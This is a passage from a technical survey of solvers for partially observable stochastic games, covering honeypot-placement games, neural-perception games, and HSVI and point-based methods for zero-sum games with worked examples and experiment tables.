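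Horák later scaled the method further by gradually adding actions to the linear program. With 14 machines and three honeypots, the two players can have up to 52 million combinations of actions. The solver starts with a few actions for each player, solves the smaller game, and looks for a better reply for either player among the actions it left out. It adds any it finds and repeats until it finds none. With two honeypots, it solved most networks of 24 machines, in less than 20 minutes on average. Finding the defender's best reply exactly is too slow with four or more honeypots, so Horák also tried a heuristic search. This version solved most 14-machine networks with up to six honeypots within two hours. On the networks that the exact version also solved, the two versions' lower bounds differed by at most 0.6%.

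The largest test used a realistic computer network with 52 nodes and 504 connections. Each potential honeypot server had three copies, and the defender could turn only one copy of one server into a decoy at a time, so that the network kept running. After 5,950 seconds, the solver guaranteed an attack cost of at least 63.3, compared with 50 for the lowest-cost path without honeypots. With two copies of each server, the guarantee rose to 69.4 because the attacker was less likely to pick a real one. Nobody can compute the exact value of a game with more than $10^{15}$ infected sets this way, so the only direct evidence of the loss from compression is the roughly 1% measured on tiny networks.

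### Continuous states seen through a neural network

If the state is continuous, as when it includes a robot's position, an α-vector with one entry per state would need infinitely many entries. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) solve one-sided games with continuous states. Player 1 sees the environment only through a neural network that maps it to one of a few labels, while player 2 sees the exact state.

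The method relies on the network's ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of these units divides the space into finitely many regions with flat sides and gives every point in a region the same label. The solver can therefore replace each α-vector with a function that is constant on each region. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* had introduced this representation for one player.

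A backup can divide the regions further. Suppose player 2 walks along a corridor that starts at 0, and the network labels positions below 0.77 "near" and all others "far". Rewards depend only on the label. At each step player 2 can stay put or move forward by 0.2. It can be "far" after one step only if it starts at 0.57 or beyond, so the first backup adds a boundary at 0.57. The next two add boundaries at 0.37 and 0.17, which makes five regions. A grid with cells 0.1 wide would miss all of these boundaries.

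In general, the solver follows each region forward through the players' actions, cuts the result wherever the value of the next function changes, and traces the pieces back. This works only if every division of the space can be refined so that all points in each new region have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each region of the original division.

Once the solver fixes player 1's stage strategy and continuation, player 2's best reply in each of the infinitely many states is the action that is worst for player 1. That action can be the same throughout a region, so the solver may not need to compute a separate choice for each state. The solver represents a belief as a finite set of weighted points, called particles, so the linear program for the lower bound has one value for each particle instead of one for each state.

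Yan and colleagues prove that the solver still stops with a gap of at most ε, assuming that the game has a value, which is not guaranteed with uncountably many states. In practice the computation is slow. They tested the solver on a pursuit game in a continuous square, where the pursuer sees only the network's estimate of which of nine cells it is in and earns 100 for each capture.

| Pursuit game | Discount factor | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time |
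|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 5.07 | 9.18 | 15 min |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 120 min |
| One pursuer | 0.9 | 22.4 | 58.9 | 120 min |
| One pursuer, coarser network | 0.99 | 34.97 | 35.97 | 3 min |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 14.1 | 39.9 | 120 min |

Only the game with the coarser network reached the required accuracy within two hours, because play could reach fewer regions. A network that makes the game faster to solve can still be bad for the pursuer. In one simulated game with the coarser network, the pursuer repeatedly misjudged which cell it was in and chose the wrong moves. The evader moved to a cell that the pursuer would never visit and stayed there.

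Another test modelled a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with the pedestrian as the all-seeing opponent. A network trained on street video classified the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. When the network detected the intention early, the solver often found a safe way to drive. From one starting point the network detected it too late, and the solver found no strategy that always avoided a crash.

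In 2024, Yan, Santos and colleagues published an online version, *HSVI-based online minimax strategies for partially observable stochastic games with neural perception mechanisms*. HSVI computes a lower and an upper bound beforehand. As in the finite solver, each player then solves one linear program at each stage of play, player 1 using the lower bound and player 2 the upper bound.

### Public actions and a leader who commits

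Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study a defender (the leader) who must deploy first and an attacker (the follower) who can learn the defender's strategy by watching. At each stage, the leader commits to a probability for each action. The follower, who knows these probabilities and the state, then replies, and both actions become public at the end of the stage. A linear program solves a single stage, but over several stages the follower's actions can reveal the state to the leader. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the follower give up a small amount of reward at each stage to hide what it knows, and prove that the result is an ε-equilibrium over a finite horizon.

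The proof assumes that the leader never infers the state from the follower's action, which seems too strong. Suppose the leader in the two-state example mixes its two actions equally. The follower then gets 3 from its first action and 4.5 from its second in state 1, and 5.5 and 5 in state 2. If the follower may give up at most 0.05 in each state, it can play the first action with probability at most 0.033 in state 1 and must play it with probability at least 0.9 in state 2. A leader that initially thought the states equally likely should therefore be at least 96% sure of state 2 after seeing the first action.

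This assumption also makes the problem harder to solve. The leader replans at every stage using a belief that leaves out this evidence, and its value can jump between neighbouring beliefs, so bounds at sampled beliefs give little information about the beliefs around them. Zheng and colleagues instead divide the belief space exactly into regions, whose number can grow doubly exponentially with the horizon. They demonstrate the method only on small two-state examples. If the leader could commit to a strategy for the whole game that used everything it had seen, each strategy's worst-case value would be linear in the starting belief, as in the basic one-sided game, and the value of the game would have no jumps.

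### Planning with several possible models

Recent work also uses one-sided games for problems without a real opponent. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* looks for a single policy that works well in the worst of several candidate models. This can be viewed as a game against an opponent who secretly picks the model at the start and makes no further decisions.

The tiger problem shows how much harder this can be than solving each model separately. Suppose that in one model the player hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and in the other an echo makes the player hear it on the wrong side 85% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.95, each model alone is worth about 19.4, since a player who knows about the echo can reverse what it hears. But if the opponent picks the model by a coin toss, the player learns nothing from the growls about where the tiger is. Opening a door then loses 45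 on average, so the player can do no better than listen forever, for a total of −20.

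## Heuristic search for general two-player zero-sum games

In most two-player zero-sum games, neither player has full information, so neither can compute the other's belief and the solvers for one-sided games no longer apply. A planner outside the game can still track the occupancy state, as in team problems, and use it to compute the game's value. But the planner must also give each player a strategy that performs well even if the opponent deviates from the plan, and a method that computes the correct value can still produce very poor strategies.

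### A correct value with an unsafe strategy

In hidden matching pennies, a planner working backwards computes the value of the second step as $\min(3p-1,\,1-2p)$, where $p$ is the probability that player 1 places heads. This is highest at $p=2/5$, which gives the correct value of 0.2.

To get player 2's strategy, the planner would look up a reply that solves the second step at $p=2/5$. At that point both guesses, and every random mixture of them, give player 1 an expected payoff of 0.2, so a solver may return "always heads". Player 1 can then place heads every time and collect 2. Only guessing heads with probability 2/5 holds player 1 to 0.2 whatever it places. Solving the second step alone does not single out this reply, because $p$ is already fixed there and player 1 cannot deviate.

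In matching pennies, only player 2 is at risk, since player 1's later action has no effect. In a longer game, both players have earlier moves that they could secretly change, so each needs protection from the other. Delage and colleagues therefore had to show how a solver can use the occupancy state to build safe strategies as well as to predict rewards.

### The shape of the value function

The first step towards such a solver was a result about the shape of the value function, by Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*. They leave the hidden state out of the occupancy state, since the two players' histories together already determine how likely each hidden state is. That leaves a probability $\xi(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ for each pair of histories, which they split into two factors:

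$$\xi(\theta_1,\theta_2)=m_1(\theta_1)\;c_1(\theta_2\mid\theta_1).$$

The marginal $m_1$ gives the probability of each of player 1's histories. The conditional $c_1$ gives the probability of each of player 2's histories given player 1's history $\theta_1$. One can also split the same distribution into $m_2$ and $c_2$ by swapping the players' roles.

Now fix player 2's strategy for the remaining steps. A player 1 with history $\theta_1$ faces a POMDP in which the hidden part is the state together with player 2's history, and $c_1$ supplies the starting belief. Let $\nu(\theta_1)$ be the best total that player 1 can get in this POMDP. On average player 1 gets $\sum_{\theta_1} m_1(\theta_1)\,\nu(\theta_1)$, which is linear in the marginal. Player 2 picks the strategy that makes this average lowest, so

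$$V^*(\xi)=\min_{\pi_2}\sum_{\theta_1}m_1(\theta_1)\,\nu_{[c_1,\pi_2]}(\theta_1).$$

A minimum of linear functions is concave, so the value is concave in player 1's marginal for a fixed $c_1$. In matching pennies, the marginal is $(p,1-p)$, "always heads" has the vector $(2,-1)$, and "always tails" has $(-1,1)$. The value is the lower of the two resulting lines. Swapping the players turns the minimum into a maximum, so the value is convex in player 2's marginal for a fixed $c_2$. This agrees with the one-sided game, where the value is convex in player 1's belief about a state that player 2 can see.

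Wiggers and colleagues first proved this for the last step, where each player acts once on private information, then extended the proof to earlier steps by backward induction. Game theorists already knew of similar shapes in repeated games, but their proofs, unlike this one, required a hidden state that never changes and players who take turns and see each other's moves.

### Why the shape is not enough for a bound

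Consider the last step of the earlier token game, in which each player guesses which room the other's token is in and a correct guess wins 1 from the other player. If player 1's token is on the left with probability $p$ and player 2's with probability $q$, the value is

$$\max(q,1-q)-\max(p,1-p).$$

Player 1's marginal is $(p,1-p)$, and its conditional is $(q,1-q)$ wherever its own token is. When a solver visits the point $p=0.7$, $q=0.8$, it computes that player 2 should guess left. Against this strategy, player 1 also guesses left and is right 80% of the time, so it gets $0.8-1=-0.2$ if its own token is on the left and 0.8 if it is on the right. The vector $(-0.2,0.8)$ gives the exact value, 0.1, at the visited point and an upper bound at every other $p$ when $q=0.8$.

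At $q=0.9$ and $p=0.7$, though, the vector still gives 0.1, which is below the true value of 0.2, so it is not a valid upper bound there. The solver could compute a new vector for $q=0.9$, but player 2 chose $q$ by randomising in an earlier step and could have chosen any number between 0 and 1. Any finite set of vectors therefore covers only finitely many values of $q$. This is why the theorem of Wiggers and colleagues did not immediately yield a solver.

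Delage and colleagues fill in the rest with a limit on how fast the value can change, as in the one-sided solver. From step $\tau$ on, every total lies between $h_\tau r_{\min}$ and $h_\tau r_{\max}$, where $h_\tau=1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-\tau-1}$ is the discounted number of steps left, so the value changes by at most

$$\lambda_\tau=\tfrac12\,h_\tau\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$$

per unit of distance.

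An upper bound at any occupancy state can now use a vector $\bar\nu$ that the solver computed for some other conditional $\tilde c_1$, provided that it pays for the difference:

$$\bar V_\tau(\xi)=\min_{(\tilde c_1,\bar\nu)}\Big[\sum_{\theta_1}m_1(\theta_1)\,\bar\nu(\theta_1)+\lambda_\tau\,\big\lVert \xi-m_1\tilde c_1\big\rVert_1\Big].$$

In the token game, $\lambda=1$ and the occupancy states for $q=0.8$ and $q=0.9$ are 0.2 apart, so the corrected upper bound is 0.3, which is loose but above the true value of 0.2. The lower bound is built the same way, except that it uses vectors over player 2's histories and the solver subtracts the correction.

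Two years earlier, *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) had built a version of HSVI on the limited rate of change alone. The resulting bound loosens much faster with distance. At $p=0.2$ and $q=0.8$, the vector above gives 0.6. The limited rate of change alone gives 1.1, which is the value of 0.1 at $p=0.7$ plus the distance of 1 to the new point. That is more than player 1 can ever get in this game, where the maximum is 1. *HSVI for zs-POSGs using Concavity, Convexity and Lipschitz Properties* (2021) combined the two kinds of structure.

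### A recursion without public strategies

HSVI also needs an equation that gives the value at one step in terms of the value at the next, known as a Bellman equation. With occupancy states, the natural candidate is

$$V^*_\tau(\xi)=\max_{d_1}\min_{d_2}\Big[r(\xi,d_1,d_2)+\gamma\,V^*_{\tau+1}\big(T(\xi,d_1,d_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the players' decision rules, $r$ is the expected reward and $T$ gives the next occupancy state.

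This looks like a game in which both players know $\xi$ at every step. Wiggers and colleagues treated it as one, arguing that rational players can be assumed to observe each other's decision rules. Delage and colleagues reject this assumption because opponents try to deceive each other. They prove that the equation holds even when the players don't announce their decision rules, so a planner can use it to compute values.

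The proof must show that the game has a value from any occupancy state onwards. The usual tool is the minimax theorem, which applies when the payoff is linear in each player's choice, but the payoff is not linear in strategies that randomise step by step. Delage and colleagues give an example with a single player who starts at 0 and takes two steps, each to the left or right, without observing anything. The player earns 1 for ending two places from the start. Always going left or always going right earns 1, but averaging the two strategies by tossing a coin before each step earns only 0.5 in expectation.

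If the player instead tosses one coin at the start and follows the chosen plan to the end, the average is 1, as linearity requires. Delage and colleagues therefore apply the minimax theorem to random choices among complete plans. They allow only choices that would have led to the given occupancy state, and show that the theorem still holds for this smaller set. A player who remembers its whole history can reproduce any such choice by randomising at each step, so the result carries over to ordinary strategies. They then derive the equation above by exchanging the order of the maximum and the minimum for the later steps.

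The equation gives the planner the correct value of 0.2 in matching pennies, but it does not rule out "always heads" because it only relates values to each other.

### Bounds that store strategies

Choosing decision rules with the bounds $\bar V$ and $\underline V$ is intractable because it requires solving a maximisation and a minimisation over a function that is neither concave nor convex. The bounds also provide values but no strategies, and combining the best rule from each step reintroduces the safety failure.

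Delage and colleagues solve both problems by bounding a different quantity, the total that player 1 gets if it uses the rule $d_1$ now and player 2 responds with its best strategy for this step and all later ones. Any particular strategy for player 2 gives an upper bound on this quantity. The solver keeps a list of such strategies. Each entry $w$ contains

- a decision rule $d_2^w$ for the current step,
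- a strategy for the later steps,
- a vector $\bar\nu^w$ that bounds what player 1 can get against that later strategy from each of its histories,
- and the conditional for which the solver computed the vector.

Against a fixed entry, player 1's bound is linear in $d_1$ because the expected reward and player 1's next marginal are both linear in $d_1$, and player 1's next conditional doesn't depend on $d_1$. Player 1's history includes the action it took, so the probability of that action cancels out when player 1 works out what player 2 has probably seen.

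The bound therefore takes the form of a matrix. Let $M(\theta_1,a_1;w)$ be the contribution to the bound, weighted by the probability of $\theta_1$, if player 1 takes action $a_1$ after $\theta_1$ and player 2 uses entry $w$. The correction for a different conditional is already part of this number. The best rule for player 1 is the solution of a linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad& v\\ \text{subject to}\quad& v\le\sum_{\theta_1,a_1}d_1(a_1\mid\theta_1)\,M(\theta_1,a_1;w)\quad\text{for every entry }w,\\ &\sum_{a_1}d_1(a_1\mid\theta_1)=1\ \text{ for every }\theta_1,\qquad d_1\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

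Its dual gives player 2 a probability $\psi(w)$ for each entry on the list:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimize}\quad&\sum_{\theta_1}u(\theta_1)\\ \text{subject to}\quad& u(\theta_1)\ge\sum_w\psi(w)\,M(\theta_1,a_1;w)\quad\text{for every }\theta_1\text{ and }a_1,\\ &\sum_w\psi(w)=1,\qquad \psi\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

The first solution gives player 1 an optimistic rule to try next. The second gives player 2 a new strategy, which is to draw an entry from $\psi$ and follow it. Dividing $u(\theta_1)$ by the probability of $\theta_1$ gives a bound on what player 1 can get against that strategy after $\theta_1$, so the solver obtains a new vector without solving any POMDP. It adds the strategy and the vector to the list for the previous step, together with the rule that player 2 used there. The lower bound works the same way, with a list of strategies for player 1.

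In matching pennies, this corrects the unsafe strategy. Suppose the first trial reaches the second step with $p=2/5$ and the solver returns "always heads" for player 2. The solver records the vector $(2,-1)$, which lists what this strategy concedes if player 1 placed heads or tails, rather than only the 0.2 it concedes at $p=2/5$. The linear program in the first step then finds that placing heads could bring 2, so the upper bound stays at 2 and player 1 places heads in the next trial. Player 2 replies with "always tails", and the solver adds its vector $(-1,1)$ to the list. The dual program can now mix the two strategies. If player 2 follows "always heads" with probability $\psi$ and "always tails" otherwise, it concedes $3\psi-1$ when player 1 places heads and $1-2\psi$ when player 1 places tails. The larger of these is smallest at $\psi=2/5$, which gives player 2 a safe strategy and lowers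 the upper bound to 0.2.

The mixing happens in the first step, when player 1 can still choose its coin. In general, each backup tests the stored strategies against everything player 1 could do one step earlier, so the backups account for every deviation by the time they reach the start.

### From the bounds to an equilibrium

At the start of the game, the only pair of histories is the empty pair, so each vector is a single number. The strategy behind the upper bound holds player 1 to at most the upper number, and the strategy behind the lower bound guarantees player 1 at least the lower number. If the two numbers differ by at most ε, the two strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

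Each strategy is a series of nested lotteries. The player draws an entry from $\psi$, follows its decision rule for one step, then draws from the lottery stored with that entry, and so on. The player can use the strategy directly or convert it into a table of action probabilities for each history. The conversion computes the probability that the strategy chooses each full sequence of actions, then divides to recover the individual action probabilities. The version that Delage and colleagues tested has to separate merged histories during this conversion, so the table can be much larger than the lists it came from.

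Either way, the solver finishes before play begins, unlike the one-sided solver. Poker programs that use continual resolving stay safe by adding moves to the game that represent the opponent's possible deviations. The method of Delage and colleagues doesn't need these moves. Its occupancy states can also leave out histories that the current strategies never reach, whereas continual resolving has to plan for them.

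### Trials and termination

The solver starts from strategies that choose every action with equal probability. It sets the first upper bounds by assuming that player 1 receives the highest possible reward at every remaining step, and the first lower bounds by assuming that player 1 receives the lowest.

As in the one-sided solver, during a trial player 1 takes its rule from the upper bound and player 2 from the lower bound. The two rules determine a single next occupancy state. If the trial reaches the last step, the solver computes an exact equilibrium of the remaining one-step game. It then goes back through the visited occupancy states and updates both lists.

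Because the rules can randomise, infinitely many occupancy states can follow each one. Delage and colleagues therefore borrow the stopping rule of the one-sided solver, with a constant that depends on the depth. A trial ends at step $\tau$ if the gap between the bounds is at most

$$\text{thr}(0)=\varepsilon,\qquad \text{thr}(\tau+1)=\frac{\text{thr}(\tau)-2\rho\lambda_\tau}{\gamma}.$$

Each trial then closes the gap for every occupancy state in a ball of radius $\rho$. Finitely many such balls cover the space, so the solver stops after finitely many trials with a gap of at most ε at the initial occupancy state.

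With a discount factor of 1, the threshold shrinks at every step, so the radius $\rho$ must be small enough to keep it positive. A smaller radius shortens trials but increases their number. In discounted games, the threshold eventually exceeds any possible gap, so trial length is bounded even if the horizon is infinite.

The guarantee is of very little use for estimating running time. In their experiments, Delage and colleagues set ε to 1% of the largest possible difference between two totals, which at horizon 4 requires a radius below 0.002, and they used half that limit. Adversarial Tiger, one of their smaller test games, can reach 13,824 pairs of histories by its fourth step. The number of balls of radius 0.001 needed to cover all probability distributions over that many pairs has more than 37,000 digits. In practice the solver visits only a tiny part of this space, but the proof can't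 be used to predict how small that part will be.

### Experiments

Delage and colleagues tested the solver on five small undiscounted games. Adversarial Tiger and Competitive Tiger, which Wiggers introduced in a 2015 master's thesis, turn the tiger problem into a contest with two hidden states. In Adversarial Tiger, one player has three actions, the other has two, and both have two observations. In Competitive Tiger, each player has four actions and three observations, so the number of histories grows much faster. Recycling Robot and the broadcast channel (MABC) are the team problems from earlier, except that player 2 now tries to minimise the reward. The fifth game is hidden matching pennies with the payoff of 2 for a match on heads, because with the ordinary payoffs the solver's initial random strategies would already be an equilibrium.

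The experiments compared HSVI with the sequence-form linear program, which solves the written-out game exactly, and with CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. They also included two methods by Wiggers, Random and Informed, which search each player's strategies separately. Each solver had one hour per game on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table gives each solver's time to reach an error of 1% or, if it ran out of time, the remaining gap as a percentage of the largest possible difference between two totals. The last column gives the better result of Wiggers's two methods.

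| Game | Horizon | HSVI | Linear program | CFR+ | Wiggers's searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Tiger | 2 | 6 s | 1 s | 18 s | 2.6% |
| Competitive Tiger | 3 | 3.8% | 48 s | 30 min | 6.1% |
| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 4.8% | 14 min | no result | 7.7% |
| Competitive Tiger | 5 | 53.3% | no result | no result | no result |
| Recycling Robot | 3 | 4 min | 1 s | 13 min | 9.2% |
| Recycling Robot | 4 | 4.9% | 13 s | 1.5% | 14.1% |
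| Recycling Robot | 5 | 10.7% | no result | no result | no result |
| Recycling Robot | 6 | 45.5% | no result | no result | no result |
| Adversarial Tiger | 3 | 2 min | 1 s | 8 s | 1.5% |
| Adversarial Tiger | 4 | 2.6% | 8 s | 13 min | 2.9% |
| MABC | 3 | 27 s | 1 s | 1 min | 4.2% |
| MABC | 4 | 4.4% | 3 s | 47 min | 18.1% |
| Matching pennies | 5 | 1 min | 1 s | 10 s | 9 min |
| Matching pennies | 6 | 8 min | 2 s | 1 min | 2.2% |

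Whenever the linear program finished, it was the best choice. On Adversarial Tiger at horizon 4, it found an exact equilibrium in 8 seconds, while HSVI still had a gap of 2.6% after an hour. HSVI reached the target sooner than CFR+ on the shorter versions of Competitive Tiger, Recycling Robot and MABC, but CFR+ did better on most of the longer games where it could still traverse the whole tree. Delage and colleagues write that HSVI loses to both methods unless they run out of time, which understates HSVI's results against CFR+.

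HSVI was the only solver to return anything for Recycling Robot at horizons 5 and 6 and for Competitive Tiger at horizon 5. Much of this advantage comes from merging equivalent histories, a technique taken from the team solver. Merging works well on Recycling Robot because neither robot's actions affect the other's battery. The linear program and CFR+ ran on the full tree, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done on a compressed one. A gap of 10.7% may still be useful, but gaps of around 50% leave the value almost undetermined.

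The table may also understate the quality of HSVI's strategies, because HSVI stops only when its bounds meet, while the other iterative methods stop when their strategies are good enough. When Delage and colleagues measured exploitability directly, HSVI's strategies were often much better than its bounds guaranteed, and on the smallest games they reached very low exploitability before those of CFR+. At the longest horizons of Recycling Robot and Competitive Tiger, the exploitability measurement also ran out of time, and the 45.5% and 53.3% in the table are differences between the bounds.

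Wiggers's two searches found reasonable strategies quickly but then made little further progress. Delage and colleagues ran each search only once, although both involve chance. HSVI kept improving, and its progress over time resembled that of double-oracle algorithms, which collect a few strategies for each player until the collection is large enough to contain an equilibrium. HSVI's lists of strategies grow in a similar way, but the strategies it adds are randomised rather than deterministic.

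Some of the slowness comes from settings that could be improved. The experiments used a rate-of-change limit of $(H-\tau)(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, twice what the theorem requires, which doubles every correction for a different conditional and halves the permitted radius. The initial bounds are as loose as possible. Delage and colleagues suggest getting better ones from one-sided games, with player 2 seeing everything for the lower bound and player 1 seeing everything for the upper bound. They also plan to delete stored strategies that no longer affect the bounds.

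Other computations are harder to avoid. Every entry in the matrix $M$ is a sum over player 2's histories, so adding one strategy to the list can mean going through every pair of histories at that step. For Competitive Tiger, that is up to three million pairs at the fourth step and 430 million at the fifth. Delage and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the game into steps and reusing values between them often did not reduce total running time. Escudie and colleagues later attributed the problems with earlier attempts of this kind to the reduction itself. They argue that the reduction must preserve the value function, the equilibrium strategies and the structure of the optimum, and that attempts without such a reduction could lead only to ad hoc algorithms.

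## Point-based solvers for general two-player zero-sum games

The HSVI solver of Delage and colleagues computes vectors that are exact for only one conditional, so it must loosen its bounds everywhere else. In 2023, Cunha, Castellini and colleagues proved that the value function has a form that makes this loosening unnecessary. Escudie and colleagues used this form to build a version of point-based value iteration (PBVI), which backs up a sample of points instead of following trials. In 2025 they added a reduction that preserves the game's equilibria. Their 2026 solver reduces the computation per backup by choosing the two players' rules one after the other.

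### Planning over what the opponent may have done

In hidden matching pennies, player 2 knows its own past decision rules but not player 1's, so from its point of view many occupancy states are possible, one for each probability $p$ with which player 1 may have placed heads. Escudie and colleagues call the set of occupancy states consistent with a player's own past rules that player's occupancy set. Each player plans over its own occupancy set as if it were the state of a one-player problem.

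When a player chooses a rule, its new set contains every occupancy state that this rule can produce together with any rule of the opponent. The player's score is the worst expected total anywhere in the final set. If player 2 guesses heads with probability $q$, the final set covers every $p$, and the worst case is that player 1 gets

$$\max(3q-1,\;1-2q).$$

"Always heads" concedes 2, while $q=2/5$ concedes only 0.2. A player who plans this way rejects the unsafe reply because the set still contains the occupancy state in which player 1 always places heads.

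The opponent's choices don't affect how a player's set changes, so the game over these sets is "transition-independent". The two players' sets always overlap in exactly one occupancy state, the one that their rules have produced, but neither player can see which one it is. For example, if player 1 has chosen $p=0.4$, its set contains only occupancy states with $p=0.4$, while player 2's contains every $p$.

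### What "lossless" requires

Escudie and colleagues call a reduction from one game to another lossless if every pair of strategies earns the same expected total payoff in both games, the equilibria of the two games correspond, and the players have the same information in both.

Escudie and colleagues argue that earlier reductions can produce equilibria that are not equilibria of the original game. In the intermediate game that Delage and colleagues solve, a planner picks rules that depend on the occupancy state, which neither player can see. "Always heads" can then be part of an equilibrium at $p=2/5$ even though it is a very poor strategy in the original game. Delage and colleagues avoid this by storing whole strategies, which Escudie and colleagues describe as ad hoc bookkeeping. The criticism concerns the intermediate game, since the solver still provably returns an ε-equilibrium of the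 original. Methods based on public beliefs instead assume that both players announce their strategies, and can end up with strategies that a real opponent could exploit.

The proof that the new reduction is lossless is short. A player's first set is known, its policy picks a rule for that set, the rule determines the next set, and so on. A policy over occupancy sets is therefore just a list of decision rules, one per step, which is an ordinary strategy. The reduction doesn't make the game any smaller. It helps because the value of a set follows from the values of the single occupancy states in it. For player 1 at step $t$,

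$$V_1(X)=\min_{\xi\in X}\big[g(\xi)+\gamma^t V^*(\xi)\big],$$

where $g(\xi)$ is the reward that player 1 expects to have collected already. For player 2 the minimum becomes a maximum. In matching pennies, player 2's set before the guess is worth the maximum of $\min(3p-1,1-2p)$ over all $p$, which is again 0.2. A solver can therefore compute values with single occupancy states and needs the sets only to justify the strategies.

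### The planner hierarchy

To find the shape of the value function, Escudie and colleagues imagine four planners, each of which knows more than the one before.

| Planner | What it knows | What it plans over |
|---|---|---|
| Focal | One player's past rules | That player's occupancy set |
| Uninformed | Both players' past rules | The occupancy state |
| Informed | Also the public observations | A separate occupancy state for each public history |
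| Marginal | Also one player's private history | The conditional for that history |

Only the focal planner produces a strategy that a player can follow. The others just compute values. If the players always either both hear an alarm or both hear nothing, the informed planner can solve the two cases separately and average their values, weighted by the probability of the alarm. The marginal planner does something similar with private information. Once player 2's history is fixed, only the hidden state and player 1's history remain uncertain, and the conditional $c_2$ gives their probabilities.

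### A maximum over sets of minima

Fix player 1's strategy for the remaining steps. Player 2 can then choose its best reply separately for each of its histories. Each deterministic reply has an α-vector, with a number for each combination of a hidden state and a history of player 1, so a strategy of player 1 comes with a finite set $\Gamma$ of vectors. Player 2 picks the lowest vector after each history, and player 1 picks the strategy with the best result:

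$$V^*(\xi)=\max_{\Gamma}\;\sum_{\theta_2}m_2(\theta_2)\;\min_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\;\sum_{s,\theta_1}c_2(s,\theta_1\mid\theta_2)\,\alpha(s,\theta_1).$$

Here $m_2(\theta_2)$ is the probability of player 2's history $\theta_2$. Public observations add only an outer average.

The last step of the token game shows the advantage over the earlier bounds. As before, $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that player 1's and player 2's tokens are on the left. If player 1 guesses left, the guess is right with probability $q$, and player 2 replies by guessing the more likely side for player 1's token. The set for this strategy has two vectors, one for each reply, and gives $q-\max(p,1-p)$. The set for guessing right gives $(1-q)-\max(p,1-p)$. The higher of the two is the exact value for every $p$ and $q$. With the bounds of Delage and colleagues, a vector computed at $q=0.8$ gave a bound of 0.3 at $p=0.7$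 and $q=0.9$, where the true value is 0.2.

*ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2024) introduced the first solver based on this shape and explained why it could not use HSVI. Each set describes a strategy available to player 1, so the representation gives only lower bounds on the value, and HSVI also needs upper bounds to decide where to search. The solver instead uses PBVI, which does not need upper bounds, and runs it again from player 2's side to approach the value from above. The 2024 version stops when the two runs' values for the start of the game are within ε of each other.

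The values are guaranteed to be pessimistic only if each set contains every reply that could hurt player 1, and a point-based solver doesn't store them all. Its backup adds one vector for each sampled conditional, corresponding to player 2's best reply there. If the solver has sampled only $p=0.7$ in the token game, the set for guessing left contains only the reply "guess left", which gives an estimate of $q-p$. At $p=0.2$ and $q=0.8$, the estimate is 0.6, while the true value is 0. The guarantee therefore depends on how densely the solver samples.

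### Choosing a rule with a linear program

Given stored sets for the next step, a backup looks for player 1's best rule at one occupancy state. The unknown $x_\Gamma(a_1\mid\theta_1)$ is the probability that player 1 takes action $a_1$ after history $\theta_1$ and then continues with the strategy behind $\Gamma$. Leaving out public observations, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad&\sum_{\theta_2}f(\theta_2)\\ \text{subject to}\quad& f(\theta_2)\le\sum_{\Gamma}\sum_{z_2}\beta_\Gamma(\theta_2,a_2,z_2)\quad\text{for every }\theta_2,a_2,\\ &\beta_\Gamma(\theta_2,a_2,z_2)\le\sum_{\theta_1,a_1}x_\Gamma(a_1\mid\theta_1)\,g_\alpha(\theta_1,\theta_2,a_1,a_2,z_2)\quad\text{for every }\Gamma,\ \alpha\in\Gamma,\ \theta_2,a_2,z_2,\\ &\sum_\Gamma\sum_{a_1}x_\Gamma(a_1\mid\theta_1)=1\quad\text{for every }\theta_1,\qquad x\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

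The number $g_\alpha$ adds the immediate reward to the discounted later value under $\alpha$, with both weighted by the probability of the two histories. The reward is divided among player 2's possible observations so that it counts only once. The first constraint lets player 2 choose the action that is worst for player 1 after each history, and the second lets it choose the worst continuation.

In the first step of matching pennies, the one stored set contains the vectors $(2,-1)$ for a guess of heads and $(-1,1)$ for a guess of tails. The program maximizes $f$ subject to $f\le3p-1$ and $f\le1-2p$, and returns $p=2/5$. The solver runs the mirrored program for player 2's strategy. A backup at $p=2/5$ in the second step may still return "always heads", but the program for the first step can mix that with a stored "always tails" to get a safe strategy that guesses heads with probability 2/5.

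A deterministic rule for player 2 assigns an action to each of its histories, so listing all such rules quickly becomes impossible. At the fourth step of Adversarial Tiger, player 2 can have 64 histories and has two actions, which gives about $1.8\times10^{19}$ rules. The program above doesn't list them, and with 20 stored sets of 30 vectors it has about 154,000 constraints. Delage and colleagues also avoid listing every rule by using only those that have already come up during solving, whereas the new program accounts for every action that player 2 could take at the current step.

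To extract a strategy, Escudie and colleagues solve the program at the starting point and use its dual to find the opponent's worst reply. The two rules determine the next occupancy state, where they repeat the process. This avoids the impractical task of going through a whole occupancy set, but following a single path is not obviously safe. In matching pennies, the path for player 2 leads to $p=2/5$, where all guesses are equally good. Re-solving the second step there could again produce "always heads" unless the strategy keeps the mixture the solver found one step earlier.

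### Sampling and pruning

Like the one-player version, the algorithm alternates between backing up its sampled points and adding new ones. It backs up from the last step to the first, and it adds conditionals that are far from those it already has.

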